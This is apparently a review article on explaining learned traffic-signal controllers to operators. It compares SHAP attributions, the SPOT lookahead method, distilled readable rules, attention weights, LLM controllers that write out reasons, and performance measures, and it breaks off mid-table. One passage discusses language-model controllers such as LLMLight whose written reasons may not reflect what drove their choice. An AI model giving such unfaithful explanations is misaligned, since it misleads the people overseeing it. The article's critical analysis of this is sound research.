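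No baseline can reveal traffic outside the detectors' range. Gozlan and Goldman simulated a vehicle that blocked a lane upstream of the sensors for ten minutes. The controller's inputs still showed the lane as lightly used, and SHAP explained a decision that looked reasonable. The explanation did not include the decision's future consequences, which Gozlan and Goldman's lookahead method is meant to show.

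At 100 decisions a second, operators would need software to pick out suspicious attributions, the scores showing how much each input influenced a decision. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (2026), which concerns communication networks, proposes checking whether attributions make physical sense before the system carries out a decision. A version for traffic signals could alert operators whenever a queue on the side road counted in favour of a green light for the main road.

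Such a check would catch some errors but miss others, because Shapley values are averages. With 30 cars on the main road and 4 on the side road, the formula gives the side-road queue an attribution of −0.75, which passes the check even though each extra side-road car in that state makes the controller favour the main road slightly more.

### Influence and justification

An input can strongly influence a decision even when the decision is bad. In the 17th training run that Zhang and colleagues examined, two junctions gave green only to west–east traffic throughout. The north–south queue grew until its cars blocked the junction. At one of these junctions, the Shapley values ranked that north–south queue as the most important input. An operator who saw only the ranking could easily conclude that the controller was serving that queue, when it never gave it a green light.

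Defenders of attribution can answer that it is supposed to direct attention, and that people should judge the decision themselves. The multi-agent specialist worked out what had gone wrong in that run. But he noticed the problem because the run combined the lowest speed loss with a mediocre reward, and he used the phase bands and the replay as well as the Shapley values.

Another of his findings better supports the defenders. In a test run, he noticed a few cars stuck in a junction after the west–east traffic should have cleared. The decision tree for that junction's actor showed that its choice depended on a different approach, which was empty. He suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting the length of each phase. An engineer could act on that advice before the next version. An operator on shift could have seen from the camera picture alone that the cars were stuck, and would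 still have had to decide whether to intervene.

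## The case for showing what each choice would lead to

Before overriding the controller, an operator who sees cars stuck on the side road has to judge whether another phase would clear them and how much it would delay traffic on the main road. Some researchers therefore think an explanation should compare the likely consequences of the controller's choice with those of the best alternative, a comparison that attribution leaves to the operator.

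*Towards Future-Based Explanations for Deep RL Network Controllers*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, argues that methods based on inputs don't fully explain the policy of a computer network's controller, and proposes explaining the policy through its expected future. The argument applies at least as well to traffic signals, whose learned policies also take later rewards into account. However, Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, found that few researchers had explored explanations of this kind.

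### Contrastive and next-step explanations

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the controller chose one phase rather than another. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it compares two phases in the same traffic. A next-step explanation describes what the controller will do next. A lookahead explanation is a contrastive explanation that also shows the simulated consequences of the chosen phase and of an alternative.

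People seem to ask contrastive questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people with no background in automated planning watched videos of plans and wrote down what they wanted to know. Some asked why an action happened when it did rather than earlier or later, which is close to asking why the side road didn't get green 20 seconds ago. In a study of the planning assistant *RADAR-X* (2020), 32 of 35 participants asked for explanations, and a fair number wanted a comparison with an alternative.

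The example junction can illustrate such a comparison. Suppose both roads are at red, a green road releases one car every 2 seconds, and changing from one road to the other takes 4 seconds. A car joins the main road every 5 seconds and the side road every 15.

| First green | Queued after 15 seconds | Longest wait after 15 seconds | Queued after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road for 15 seconds, then side road | 8 main, 5 side | 75 seconds (side road) | 11 main, 1 side |
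| Side road for 10 seconds, then main road | 15 main, 1 side | 25 seconds (main road) | 10 main, 2 side |

After 15 seconds, serving the main road first leaves 13 cars queued instead of 16. After 30 seconds, both plans leave 12, although serving the main road first has saved a little waiting. A forecast that stopped at 15 seconds would therefore exaggerate the advantage of the main-road-first plan. An operator who cares most about the driver who has already waited a minute might still prefer the other plan.

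Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) address the cut-off problem by explaining an action through its expected outcomes at each future time step, so an operator could see the lead shrink. *CrystalBox*, by Patel and colleagues, instead splits the expected future reward into its parts. For a signal whose reward penalises both queues and phase changes, the display could show that the controller held a green mainly to avoid the penalty for changing phase.

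### Studies with drivers and robot users

The largest of these studies with people concerns automated driving. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025), 800 online participants took part in simulated drives in which an AI planner controlled the car. Stochastic planning means choosing actions whose results are uncertain. The comparison group saw only a moving graphical display, and the others received explanations that software generated from the planner's reasoning during the drive.

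Goldman's summary in the seminar report *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, lists three kinds of explanation: Plan-next, Contrastive and Value. Plan-next is a next-step explanation, and Contrastive describes what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Value presumably concerns how good the planner expected the outcome to be. The researchers also tried three schedules for showing the explanations.

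Participants who got explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding than those who saw only the display. Understanding rose significantly among people who had used driver-assistance features before, and among newcomers who didn't initially distrust them. Trust rose only in a narrower set of participants, including people over 60 who had used these features and didn't initially distrust them.

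Those results are encouraging for people riding in a car, but they don't show that anyone would intervene at better moments. Participants rated their own misunderstanding, and higher trust helps only if the system is trustworthy. The effects on understanding and trust also depended on who the participants were, so traffic operators may not follow the same pattern. *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier pair of online driving studies, similarly found that explaining the risk and the car's planned action could reduce discomfort and increase understanding.

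A smaller experiment with a robot planner comes closer to the decision an operator faces. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), 99 people judged whether a robot's proposed route matched a preference the researchers had given them. Everyone saw the route on a map, with its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also got an explanation comparing the route with up to three alternatives, and they judged significantly better and more confidently than the others. This is decent evidence that seeing the rejected options helps people check a choice, at least when the forecasts are correct and people have time to consider them.

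Control room operators need explanations they can read quickly. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) found that explaining only selected moves reduced reading time but conveyed less. Explanations that combined all three factors under study didn't improve understanding as the researchers had expected. Yet the 82 participants in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) preferred explanations with ample information, and wanted them to cover the strategy rather than a single action. An operator supervising 500 junctions doesn't have time to read that much about every decision.

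### How SPOT produces its advice

SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), which Gozlan and Goldman presented in August 2026, applies the contrastive idea to a learned signal controller. It needs access to the policy and to a traffic simulator, but not to the neural network's internal workings. Their controller runs one simulated four-way junction with four phases and makes a decision every 5 seconds.

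1. **Sample the policy.** From the current state, the software draws 100 phases at random, using the probabilities that the policy assigns to them. A phase with a probability of 90% comes up about 90 times.
2. **Build the tree.** The simulator plays out each phase it has drawn for 5 seconds. The software then draws another 100 phases from each resulting state, and continues to a depth of three decisions.
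3. **Extract two paths.** One path follows the controller's choice, and the other is the most plausible alternative.
4. **Label the trends.** Along each path, the software tracks the rewards, the critic's estimates of future reward, the policy's confidence, the queues and traffic density in each lane, and the advantage of each action (how much better it is than the policy's average choice). It labels each series by how much it changed and whether it moved steadily in one direction, then discards weak signals.
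5. **Score the paths.** Each remaining signal casts a vote for the chosen phase or for the alternative. A high total produces the label TRUST, a middling one WATCH, and a strongly negative one INTERVENE.

The operator gets a one-paragraph summary with the label, the main signals behind it and the controller's confidence. An INTERVENE summary also includes the preferred phase and a reason.

Three decisions at 5-second intervals cover about 15 seconds, less than a typical side-road green and its clearance. The critic's estimates cover a longer period, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a reward five minutes ahead still counts for 55% of its value. But those estimates come from the controller's own training, so they are a poor check on whether the controller has learned something wrong.

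The alternative path also depends on the controller, because it is sampled from the controller's own policy. If the policy gives a phase a probability of 1%, 100 draws will miss it 37% of the time. The phase an experienced operator would have chosen may therefore never appear, and it is most likely to be missing when the controller gives a wrong phase a high probability. Letting the operator name the alternative, as in RADAR-X, would avoid this.

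The trend labels also look fragile. SPOT treats a change as negligible if it is under 20% of the size of the critic's estimate for the current state, and as large if it is over 60%. If that estimate is −10, any change smaller than 2 is negligible. A probability can't change by more than 1, so even a fall in the policy's confidence from 0.95 to 0.30 would count as negligible. If the estimate were close to zero, tiny changes would count as large.

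### The blocked lane

Gozlan and Goldman chose their blocked-lane scenario to show that lookahead can warn of problems the detectors miss. A stationary vehicle appeared on the northbound lane ten minutes into an hour-long simulation, at step 120, and traffic queued behind it, out of the detectors' range, until step 240.

At step 122, the controller strongly favoured keeping the current phase, but the SPOT display showed INTERVENE and named another phase that would reduce expected waiting. At step 172, the display showed TRUST.

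The warning at step 122 came only 10 seconds after the blockage began, and the reassurance at step 172 came 260 seconds after. If a car reached the blocked lane every 10 seconds, the hidden queue would have been one car long at the warning and 26 cars long at the reassurance. The warning may therefore have had little to do with the blockage. Running the same traffic without the stationary vehicle would show whether it did.

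The TRUST label at step 172 could still have been correct, because SPOT compares phases and the controller may have picked the best one available. But an operator could easily take the label to mean that nothing was wrong at the junction, even though a lane had been blocked for more than four minutes.

The demonstration covers a single simulated junction and includes no user study, so it can't show whether operators would make better decisions with SPOT. Gozlan and Goldman list a user study as future work.

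### What the simulator already knew

At every point in SPOT's tree, the policy receives the same limited detector readings, in which the blocked lane looks light. Gozlan and Goldman acknowledge this and say that SPOT captures the downstream effects of the blockage instead. Those effects must come mostly from the simulator, which moves the cars and adds up their waiting time. The comparison with SHAP doesn't show that lookahead would do better with the same information, because the simulator almost certainly contained the stationary vehicle and SHAP had only the detector readings.

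In the seminar report by Baier and colleagues, Simon Lucas notes that a simulation model must be fast and copyable to be useful for this kind of search. Software can copy a simulated street, including the stationary vehicle, and run the copy forward, but a city has to reconstruct its real traffic from detectors, cameras and navigation data. If none of these picked up the vehicle, it would be missing from the model, and traffic in the simulated lane would flow freely whichever phase got green.

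Lookahead could still be useful once somebody has found the blockage. An operator who saw the vehicle on a camera could add it to the model, and the simulator could then estimate how each phase would affect the queue behind it, which is hard to do by eye.

Speed is another obstacle. With four phases, a tree of depth three can need 84 simulated steps, even if repeated choices share a branch. An operator's 500 junctions make 100 decisions a second, so building a tree for every decision could take 8,400 simulated steps a second.

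### When the forecast is wrong

A forecast from bad data can look more convincing than one from good data. Suppose the side-road detector at the example junction has failed and reports 0 cars instead of 4. The display would forecast 9 queued cars after 15 seconds if the main road goes first, and 16 if the side road does. Letting the main road go first would appear to leave 7 fewer cars queued, when the real difference is 3, so an operator would see less reason to override.

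Other errors make the worse choice look better. If traffic has filled the main road beyond the junction, as on Songhu Road in Shanghai, main-road cars can't leave on green. Serving the main road first then leaves 20 cars queued after 15 seconds instead of the predicted 13. If the side road's cars turn onto a clear road, serving them first still leaves 16, so it is the better choice.

Software could check short forecasts quickly by comparing each one with the detector counts 15 seconds later, and could hide the display at junctions where the errors were large. This check would catch the full exit road but not the failed detector, which would corrupt both the forecast and the measurement. It would also test only the forecast for the phase that ran, not the one for the rejected phase.

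Wrong explanations may also damage trust in a controller that is working well. In the simulated driving study *What did my car say?* (2025), 232 people rated an automated car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. They were passengers, but a signal operator who had seen several bad forecasts might well react the same way.

### An explanation or a second recommender

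SPOT's three labels add advice on what the operator should do about the forecast. SPOT derives them from its own votes and thresholds, which the controller never used to choose a phase. Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough samples, the tree recovers the policy's most probable action. This proof is useful because it guarantees faithfulness to the policy's preference, but it doesn't establish that the forecast is accurate or that INTERVENE is good advice.

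An INTERVENE label is better understood as a disagreement between two programs, SPOT and the policy. If SPOT is more reliable, engineers could use it to choose the phases without involving the operator, and if it is less reliable, the operator needs some other reason to follow the label. The disagreement may still be worth showing, because the operator can check the junction on a camera that neither program uses. But labels would have to be rare. If only 1% of decisions were labelled, an operator with 500 junctions would see 3,600 labels an hour and might start following them without checking.

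Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) make the forecast part of the decision by changing the controller. Their network first predicts outcomes that people have defined, then calculates the value of each action from those predictions. A signal controller of this kind might predict how many cars will clear the intersection and how many drivers will wait over a minute. It would choose between two phases based on the difference in these predictions. The predictions could be wrong, but the operator would then see the controller's own mistake. Unlike SPOT, this method can't be added to a controller that a city already has.

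### Stepping through a planner's forecast

An automated planner also makes its forecast as part of the decision, because it uses an explicit model of the roads to search for a series of signal changes that is predicted to reduce congestion. A learned policy picks one phase at a time and produces no such series, so SPOT has to run the policy in a simulator to generate possible futures.

The *Traffic Signal Plans Explorer*, by Doria, Percassi and colleagues, displays plans of the first kind. The planner uses PDDL+, a language for describing problems in which actions interact with continuous processes such as traffic flow. Its model gives each road a fixed capacity and each movement an expected rate of turning vehicles. The Explorer takes this model and a time-stamped simulation of the plan, and produces a web map on which roads range from green when empty to red when full. Tables beside the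 map list the state of every junction and road.

Users can play the simulation, step forwards or backwards, or jump to a particular step. An engineer answering a complaint about a long queue could go back to the minute in question and check whether the plan had predicted it. If it hadn't, the model or its data was probably wrong. A separate adapter replays the plan with individual vehicles in SUMO, the traffic simulator that Gozlan and Goldman used.

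Doria and colleagues say that signal plans from this line of research have brought benefits in real deployments in the UK, which no one has shown for SPOT. However, they don't report a user study of the Explorer itself. The forecast also relies on the planner's assumptions, so if more drivers turn left than the model predicts, the plan and its explanation will both be wrong but still agree with each other.

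The Explorer displays the plan the planner chose, but letting people modify it is future work. An operator considering an override would have to get an alternative plan from somewhere else and have it simulated before comparing the two.

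## The case for controllers whose reasoning can be read

Attribution bars and lookahead displays come from software separate from the controller, so they can be wrong even when the signals are running normally. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing the neural network with a rule short enough to read. Engineers can then read the formula that chooses the phase instead of relying on a separate explanation.

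Defenders of readable rules claim only that engineers can work out what such a rule will do, and change it, more easily than they could with a neural network. A readable rule can still be a bad one, and it will make bad choices when a detector fails.

### An early version from 2020

*Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) argues that transport agencies, which are liable for drivers' safety, wouldn't adopt a controller they couldn't interpret and regulate. The paper's controller scores every permitted combination of phases and gives green to the one with the highest score. The paper calls the scoring function "regulatable" if raising any one input always pushes the score in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. For example, if lengthening a queue raises a combination's score when 3 cars are waiting, it can't lower the score when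 30 are waiting.

They illustrate this with a simple version that adds up weighted measurements. Traffic has built up in an eastbound left-turn lane, but the westbound phases keep their green because they score 22.53 against 19.31. The largest single term, 11.04, comes from the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. Without it, the westbound phases would score 11.49 and lose the green. An engineer who thinks the eastbound lane is too short for its queue can raise the weight on that queue, which contributes 5.32 to the eastbound score. The gap is 3.22, so an increase of about 61% would reverse this decision.

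Ault and colleagues tested a fuller version in a simulation of a busy junction in Murray, Utah. The readable function ran the lights while a neural network learned in the background, and the function learned to copy the network's preferred phase. The readable function cut delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control. The actuated controller could hold a green for 300 seconds, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. A neural network that controlled the lights directly still did better than the readable function trained this way.

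The function for the Utah junction had 352 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 4,610 in the small network for the example junction, but still too many for anyone to keep in mind. Ault and colleagues assumed that a regulatable function is interpretable and didn't test this with people.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the inputs don't change independently. When one more car stops, the number of stopped cars rises but their average stopped time falls, so the phase's priority can drop. The definition even allows a rule in which a longer queue always lowers a phase's priority.

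### Reading a rule on the example junction

A much shorter rule shows the appeal better. Suppose the controller at the example junction gives green to the road with the higher priority:

priority = vehicles queued + 0.2 × longest wait in seconds

| Weight on waiting | Main road | Side road | Green goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 4 + 12 = 16 | Side road |
| 0.1 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 4 + 6 = 10 | Main road |

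At a weight of 0.2, five seconds of waiting count as much as one queued car, and at 0.1, ten seconds do. The two roads tie at a weight of 0.16.

An engineer can use the rule to predict what the signal will do. If the main road stays at 12 cars and a 10-second wait, 4 cars on the side road get a green light after 50 seconds at the higher weight and after 90 seconds at the lower one. If residents complain about the side road, the engineer knows which number to change and by roughly how much.

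The rule also gives the exact contribution of each input, without a baseline or sampling. Of the side road's 16 points, 12 come from the wait and 4 from the queue. Anyone who reads the rule can also find one weakness before it is installed. If the side-road detector fails and reports no cars and no wait, the side road scores 0 and never gets a green light while the main road has a car.

The rule's effect over time is harder to see. Suppose the side road gets the green by 16 to 14 and the controller decides again 5 seconds later. Two cars have gone through and two remain. If the next driver has waited 35 seconds, the side road scores 2 + 7 = 9. The main road now has 13 cars and a 15-second wait, so it scores 13 + 3 = 16 and gets the green back. The side road has had only 5 seconds of green, less than the usual minimum for a side street, and both roads lose another 4 seconds to the change.

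The formula doesn't show any of this, even though it has only two terms. A bonus for the phase that already has green would prevent this, but it would have to be more than 7 points here.

### SymLight's search for a formula

*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) uses a computer to search for a formula that scores each traffic movement from eight measurements of the lane that vehicles leave and the lane they enter. The scores of the movements in a phase are then added up. The formula can contain at most six operators, chosen from addition, negation, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum.

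The search writes each formula as a list of symbols. For example, LI × DI² becomes [×, LI, ×, DI, DI]. The number of symbols still missing is 1 plus the number of inputs that the operators need, minus the length of the list. Here that is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0, so the formula is complete. The program builds such lists by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo:

1. **Select.** Starting from an empty list, the program follows the most promising symbols. It usually picks the one with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the best result found so far after adding that symbol, N is the number of visits to the current list, n is the number of times the program has tried the symbol there, and c is a constant. The second term favours symbols it has rarely tried.
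2. **Expand.** It adds a symbol it hasn't tried at that point.
3. **Complete.** It fills in the rest at random, favouring combinations that appear in the ten best formulas so far.
4. **Test.** It runs the formula in a traffic simulator and uses the average travel time to update Q for every symbol on the path.

For one junction in Hangzhou, the search found this rule:

priority = LI × DI²

LI is the number of vehicles in the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. DI is the share of vehicles at the junction that are close enough to get through in one green. The search also found LI × min(DI, DI²), which is the same rule as LI × DI² because DI is never more than 1.

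If the lanes at the example junction have equal capacity and every car is close enough to count, this formula makes priority grow with the cube of the queue. The main road's 12 cars then score 27 times as much as the side road's 4. The 60-second wait does not affect the score, because none of the eight inputs measures waiting time. A single car on the side road could wait for as long as the main road had at least two cars.

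A controller that minimises average travel time may leave one driver waiting a very long time, because a single long wait hardly changes the average. Many operators would find that unacceptable. An engineer who reads the controller's formula can spot the problem in a minute, but noticing the same behaviour in a neural network could take many simulated hours.

In simulation, the formulas matched or beat the neural controllers that Liao and colleagues trained. With the formulas, average travel time at the Hangzhou junction was 90 seconds, compared with 103 for the best neural controller. At a second Hangzhou junction it was 119 seconds compared with 121, and on a Los Angeles network it was 410 seconds compared with 490.

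Some of these gaps may reflect unstable training. One neural controller, MPLight, averaged 120 seconds at the first junction, with a standard deviation of 43. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 seconds for another neural controller, CoLight, on a network with the same name. If the two set-ups are comparable, SymLight's lead there is closer to 6% than 12%.

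Liao and colleagues capped the number of mathematical operators in each formula, interpreted two formulas themselves and counted how often each measurement appeared in the best formulas. They didn't measure readability directly. Finding out whether traffic engineers can predict a formula's behaviour would require a test with people.

### PPL-TSC and its teachers

Xie and colleagues start with a neural controller that already works, which they call the teacher. Their method, PPL-TSC, searches for a short program that makes similar choices, a process called distillation.

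1. **Record.** The teacher runs in a simulator, and the software saves each traffic state with the phase it chose.
2. **Generate.** A language model writes five scoring functions and revises them over up to five generations.
3. **Review.** Software rejects functions that crash or break basic traffic principles. More demand must not lower a phase's score, and a phase must not lose points for already being green.
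4. **Calibrate.** Each junction gets one fixed offset per phase, chosen to make the function agree with the teacher as often as possible.
5. **Evaluate.** A revised function replaces its parent only if it gets a higher combined score for agreement and travel time.

The combined score is F + P. F is the share of recorded states in which the function and the teacher choose the same phase. P is 1 if the function's average travel time is no longer than the teacher's. If it is longer by a fraction x, P falls to e⁻ˣ. A function whose average travel time is 10% longer than the teacher's therefore loses about 0.095, the same as if it disagreed with the teacher in another 9.5% of states.

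These are three of the rules it found, before the offsets:

| Teacher and network | Score for each phase | Teacher's travel time | Rule's travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLight, a Hangzhou junction | total pressure + highest pressure + 0.15 if already green | 86.0 s | 84.0 s |
| FRAP, an Atlanta corridor | vehicles ÷ 17 + 0.2 if already green | 255.0 s | 245.0 s |
| CoLight, an Atlanta corridor | vehicles + 0.2 × vehicles² if already green | 339.2 s | 317.9 s |

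Pressure is the number of vehicles before the junction minus the number after it, scaled to a common range.

FRAP's rule is the easiest to read. Its bonus of 0.2 has the same effect as 3.4 vehicles, so when offsets are equal, a red phase can replace the green one only if it has at least four more vehicles.

CoLight's rule looks just as simple but behaves very differently. An engineer can find this out with a calculator, but might not think to check. Suppose the rule counts vehicles directly, the offsets are equal, and the example junction's main road is green with 12 cars. The main road scores 12 + 0.2 × 144 = 40.8, so the side road would need 41 cars to get the green. Once the main road is down to 4 cars, it scores 7.2, and the side road needs only 8.

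The offsets are less readable than the formulas. At the Hangzhou junction, MPLight's rule has offsets of 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34 for its four phases. The last phase's offset is 0.76 below the highest, a gap about five times the bonus for staying green. An engineer can change that offset, but it comes from imitating the teacher and has no stated traffic reason.

Xie and colleagues assess readability by explaining what each term in a rule means for traffic and checking the rules against traffic principles. The rules are also small. Those distilled from FRAP store about 12 numbers on average, compared with 1,369 for the network. But the CoLight example suggests that size is a poor guide to how easily people can predict what a rule will do. The checks cover only sampled traffic states, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a rule could pass them and still behave badly in other states.

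The comparison tested each neural controller against rules distilled from it on 35 combinations of road network and traffic. When each combination had its own rule, the rule matched or beat CoLight in 17 of them, MPLight in 21 and FRAP in 24. The average gain over CoLight was 11.5%, but much of this came from CoLight's poor performance in Manhattan, where the average travel time was 1,669 seconds with CoLight, 608 with the rules distilled from it and 195 with MPLight itself. MPLight is the fairer comparison, and the rules distilled from it were only 0.5% faster on average.

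The two kinds of controller also performed about equally when Xie and colleagues simulated a traffic surge or an accident that closed an approach. The rules matched or beat their teachers in 223 of 420 cases. So a city may give up little performance by choosing a readable rule, but it shouldn't expect the rule to perform much better in an emergency.

### When a rule differs from its teacher

The rules in the 35-combination tests matched their teachers' choices 48% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the teacher. How much this matters depends on whether the rules or the teacher controls the lights.

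The disagreement is a serious problem if the neural network still controls the signals and the rule only explains its choices. With MPLight, the rule and the network agreed 73% of the time on average. At a junction that makes 720 decisions an hour, the rule would give the wrong phase about 194 times an hour, which is the kind of error that readable controllers are supposed to prevent.

If the rule replaces the neural network, the mismatch disappears, but the city then has a new controller and can't rely on tests of the old one. EcoLight is a small neural network that only decides whether to keep the current phase or move to the next. The rules distilled from it had the highest agreement of all, 84%, yet they increased average travel time by 18%. At 12 junctions in Jinan, agreement was also 84%, but travel time rose from 379 to 765 seconds.

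Xie and colleagues explain that a wrong switch changes the choices available at the next step, so errors accumulate. The original rules also scored each phase using only the traffic it served, while EcoLight used traffic on both the red and green approaches. When the rules used both, agreement rose to 94% and travel time fell to 2.7% below EcoLight's.

Imitating the teacher more closely doesn't always improve traffic control. In a separate comparison, rules selected only for agreement with the teachers reached 68% agreement but had travel times 14% worse than the teachers', while rules selected only for performance reached 55% agreement and had travel times 13% better. A readable controller that performs well may therefore be a poor explanation of the network it came from.

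### Short rules on large networks

Cars leaving one junction arrive at the next, so an engineer who understands a rule at one junction can't work out its effect across a city just by adding up its effects at each junction.

Xie and colleagues tested rules in new cities without adjusting them. They adapted π-Light, another method that produces short programs, to learn from MPLight. The median travel time in Jinan was 972 seconds with π-Light's programs from Atlanta, compared with 311 seconds with programs learned locally. With PPL-TSC's rules from Atlanta, it was 310 seconds. All of these programs were compact, so being short and readable didn't ensure that a rule would work well in a new city.

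Some rules can be analysed mathematically. Max-pressure control chooses the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. *EvoSignal* (2026), a study of program-based controllers, notes that max-pressure has proven stability guarantees under certain modelling assumptions. MPLight's distilled rule is closely related but has extra terms and offsets, so the proof doesn't automatically apply.

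A city would still have to test a readable rule in a simulation of its own roads, as it would a neural network, but the rule is easier to correct after a bad result. If a side street fills up, an engineer can look for the term responsible, change it and run the simulation again, whereas a network would usually need retraining.

### Whether attention weights explain a choice

Attention weights can make a controller partly readable. The controller by Kwesiga and colleagues is still a neural network, but it displays its attention weights. A separate check blocks phase changes that would break timing or safety constraints.

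These weights seem more trustworthy than an explanation added afterwards because they are part of the calculation. But a high weight on the side road means only that its data made up a large share of the weighted information. It doesn't show whether that data counted for or against giving the side road green, because a network normally processes the weighted information further before it chooses.

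*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of automated driving, cites earlier research showing that attention weights don't necessarily reflect a model's reasoning. It also found that networks trained with a penalty for getting too close to other road users paid more attention to them in 16 of 26 scenarios, even when no collision was imminent. A signal engineer could perhaps use attention weights in a similar way, to check whether a reward for shorter waits had made a controller attend to waiting times. This would help assess the training, but it wouldn't explain individual decisions.

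Attention weights can also hide how much traffic there is. *BEVLight* (2026), which describes a signal controller that uses drone images, points out that weights that add up to one don't directly preserve the amount of traffic. If weights followed queue lengths, queues of 12 and 4 cars would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and so would queues of 3 cars and 1. The controller's network is therefore also given a separate traffic total. For the same reason, a control-room display would need to show the actual queues beside the weights.

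A direct test of whether attention explains the choice is to change one input at a time. If attention does explain it, changing heavily weighted inputs should affect the phase scores more than changing lightly weighted ones. Kwesiga and colleagues report agreement with traffic-engineering principles, which isn't a test of this kind.

### Language models that write out their reasons

When a language model controls the signals, the operator gets an explanation in ordinary sentences. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the traffic at a junction in text and adds a description of the task, some common-sense knowledge about signal control and a list of available phases. The model writes out its reasoning and then picks a phase. The group also trained a specialised model, LightGPT, first to imitate GPT-4's choices and the reasons behind them, and then to improve its actions using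 evaluations from a second program, the critic.

Later systems extend the idea. According to *EvoSignal*, Traffic-R1 trains a smaller language model by reinforcement learning and lets junctions communicate. *VLALight* (2026) uses four roadside videos at each junction and switches between fast and slow reasoning. It was tested in simulated traffic, with a fixed 25-second green followed by 5 seconds of yellow.

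Lai and colleagues report that LLMLight performed strongly on nine real-world and synthetic datasets, and they list interpretability as one of its advantages. An operator at the example junction might read that the side road should get green because its drivers have waited a minute, which is much easier to understand than a table of attention weights.

But the model's stated reason may not describe what determined its choice. *EvoSignal* objects that a verbal reason does not reveal the complete decision rule or show that the reason faithfully explains why the model selected a phase. The critic used to train LightGPT evaluates actions, so that stage of training could improve the model's choices without making its stated reasons any more accurate.

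Engineers could test the model's written reasons in a simulator. If the written reason for choosing the side road was the 60-second wait, they could rerun the same state with the wait cut to 10 seconds. If the model still chooses the side road but the written reason changes, the wait probably didn't decide the first choice. They could also swap the order in which the prompt lists the two roads. If that changes the chosen phase, the order influenced the choice, and the written reason would be unlikely to mention it.

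Traffic staff who only read the sentences would miss both problems, because a false reason can be perfectly good traffic engineering.

Even a faithful sentence explains only one decision. An engineer who reads "the side road has waited a minute" can't calculate whether the model would have acted at 50 seconds. The engineer also has no weight to lower from 0.2 to 0.1, and would have to reword the prompt or retrain the model, then test it again to find out what had changed.

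### Language models that write the program

*EvoSignal* keeps the language model but uses it only at the design stage, so the finished program runs the signals without one. The model revises a control program 200 times, starting from 11 programs based on established ideas such as max-pressure. After each simulation, separate software reports where queues built up and whether the phases matched demand, and the model uses these reports in later revisions.

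Each program has three parts. One calculates traffic measurements, another scores the phases locally, and a third can adjust those scores for conditions elsewhere on the network:

final score = local score + g × network adjustment

The number g sets how much the wider network affects the controller's choices. An engineer who suspects that conditions further down the road caused a strange choice can check the adjustment separately.

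In each of five simulated scenarios in Jinan and Hangzhou, *EvoSignal*'s main program cut waiting time by 16.8% to 49.2% compared with the best of 12 other methods, which included LLMLight with GPT-4, LightGPT and Traffic-R1. The comparison somewhat favours *EvoSignal* because it took the other methods' results from earlier benchmarks and selected its own best program from several runs. However, it chose the program on one scenario and ran it unchanged on the other four. This is fairly good evidence, at least in simulation, that a controller can perform well without reasoning in words at every decision.

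Its programs can be harder to read than SymLight's formulas because the scoring may include conditions and earlier decisions. An engineer might have to trace several steps of code to find out why the side road waited.

Language models can also misdescribe the programs they write. PPL-TSC asks the model for a short rationale with each function, and that rationale may be as unreliable as LLMLight's. An unreliable rationale does less harm in PPL-TSC, because an engineer can check it against the code that runs the lights.

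## The case for performance measures and hard limits instead of reasons

A city can also supervise the controller through hard limits and traffic measurements, without explaining its decisions. The limits stop the signals from doing anything dangerous, and the measurements show whether the signals are working well. On this view, an operator needs to know that drivers on the side road have waited four minutes, but not why the controller chose the main road 48 times in a row.

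Performance measures and hard limits work with any controller, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. An operator with 500 junctions can also answer a few alarms an hour but can't read 100 explanations a second. A measured delay is direct evidence of what happened to drivers, whereas an explanation can be convincing and wrong.

### What supporters say and what agencies do

The main promoters of performance measures don't claim that operators can do without reasons. FHWA tells agencies to write down what they need from a signal system, turn those needs into requirements, and check that the system meets both. An adaptive system could pass these checks without anyone understanding any of its decisions. But in its 2012 guidance, FHWA also asked for records that help explain the system's behaviour, so it evidently wanted explanations as well as checks.

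According to *Implementation of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures*, an article on practice in Utah, Las Vegas and Indiana, the measures can also show when traffic has changed beyond what the controller can handle. That would be useful for a learned policy, which may behave badly in traffic unlike its training data.

In practice, agencies come closer to supervising by results alone. Evaluations of adaptive signals mostly measure travel time, stops and delay, judging by the studies in the Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*. One of those studies, from Omaha in 1999, found that an adaptive system called SPOT had increased all three. Seeing that SPOT was making traffic worse did not require understanding its decisions. Maryland's transport department also used performance measures to check its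 adaptive corridors, according to the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), a review of how US states use them.

### From an event log to a measure

Many modern controllers log events, such as a phase turning green or a car reaching a detector, to a tenth of a second. The standard list grew from 45 kinds of event in 2008 to 117 in 2019. Signal performance measures are statistics that software computes from these logs.

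Arrivals on green is the share of a phase's vehicles that reach the signal while it is green. Suppose the example junction's main road has a detector 70 metres before the stop line, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 5 seconds. One cycle might produce this log:

| Time | Event | Car reaches the signal | Main-road signal at that moment |
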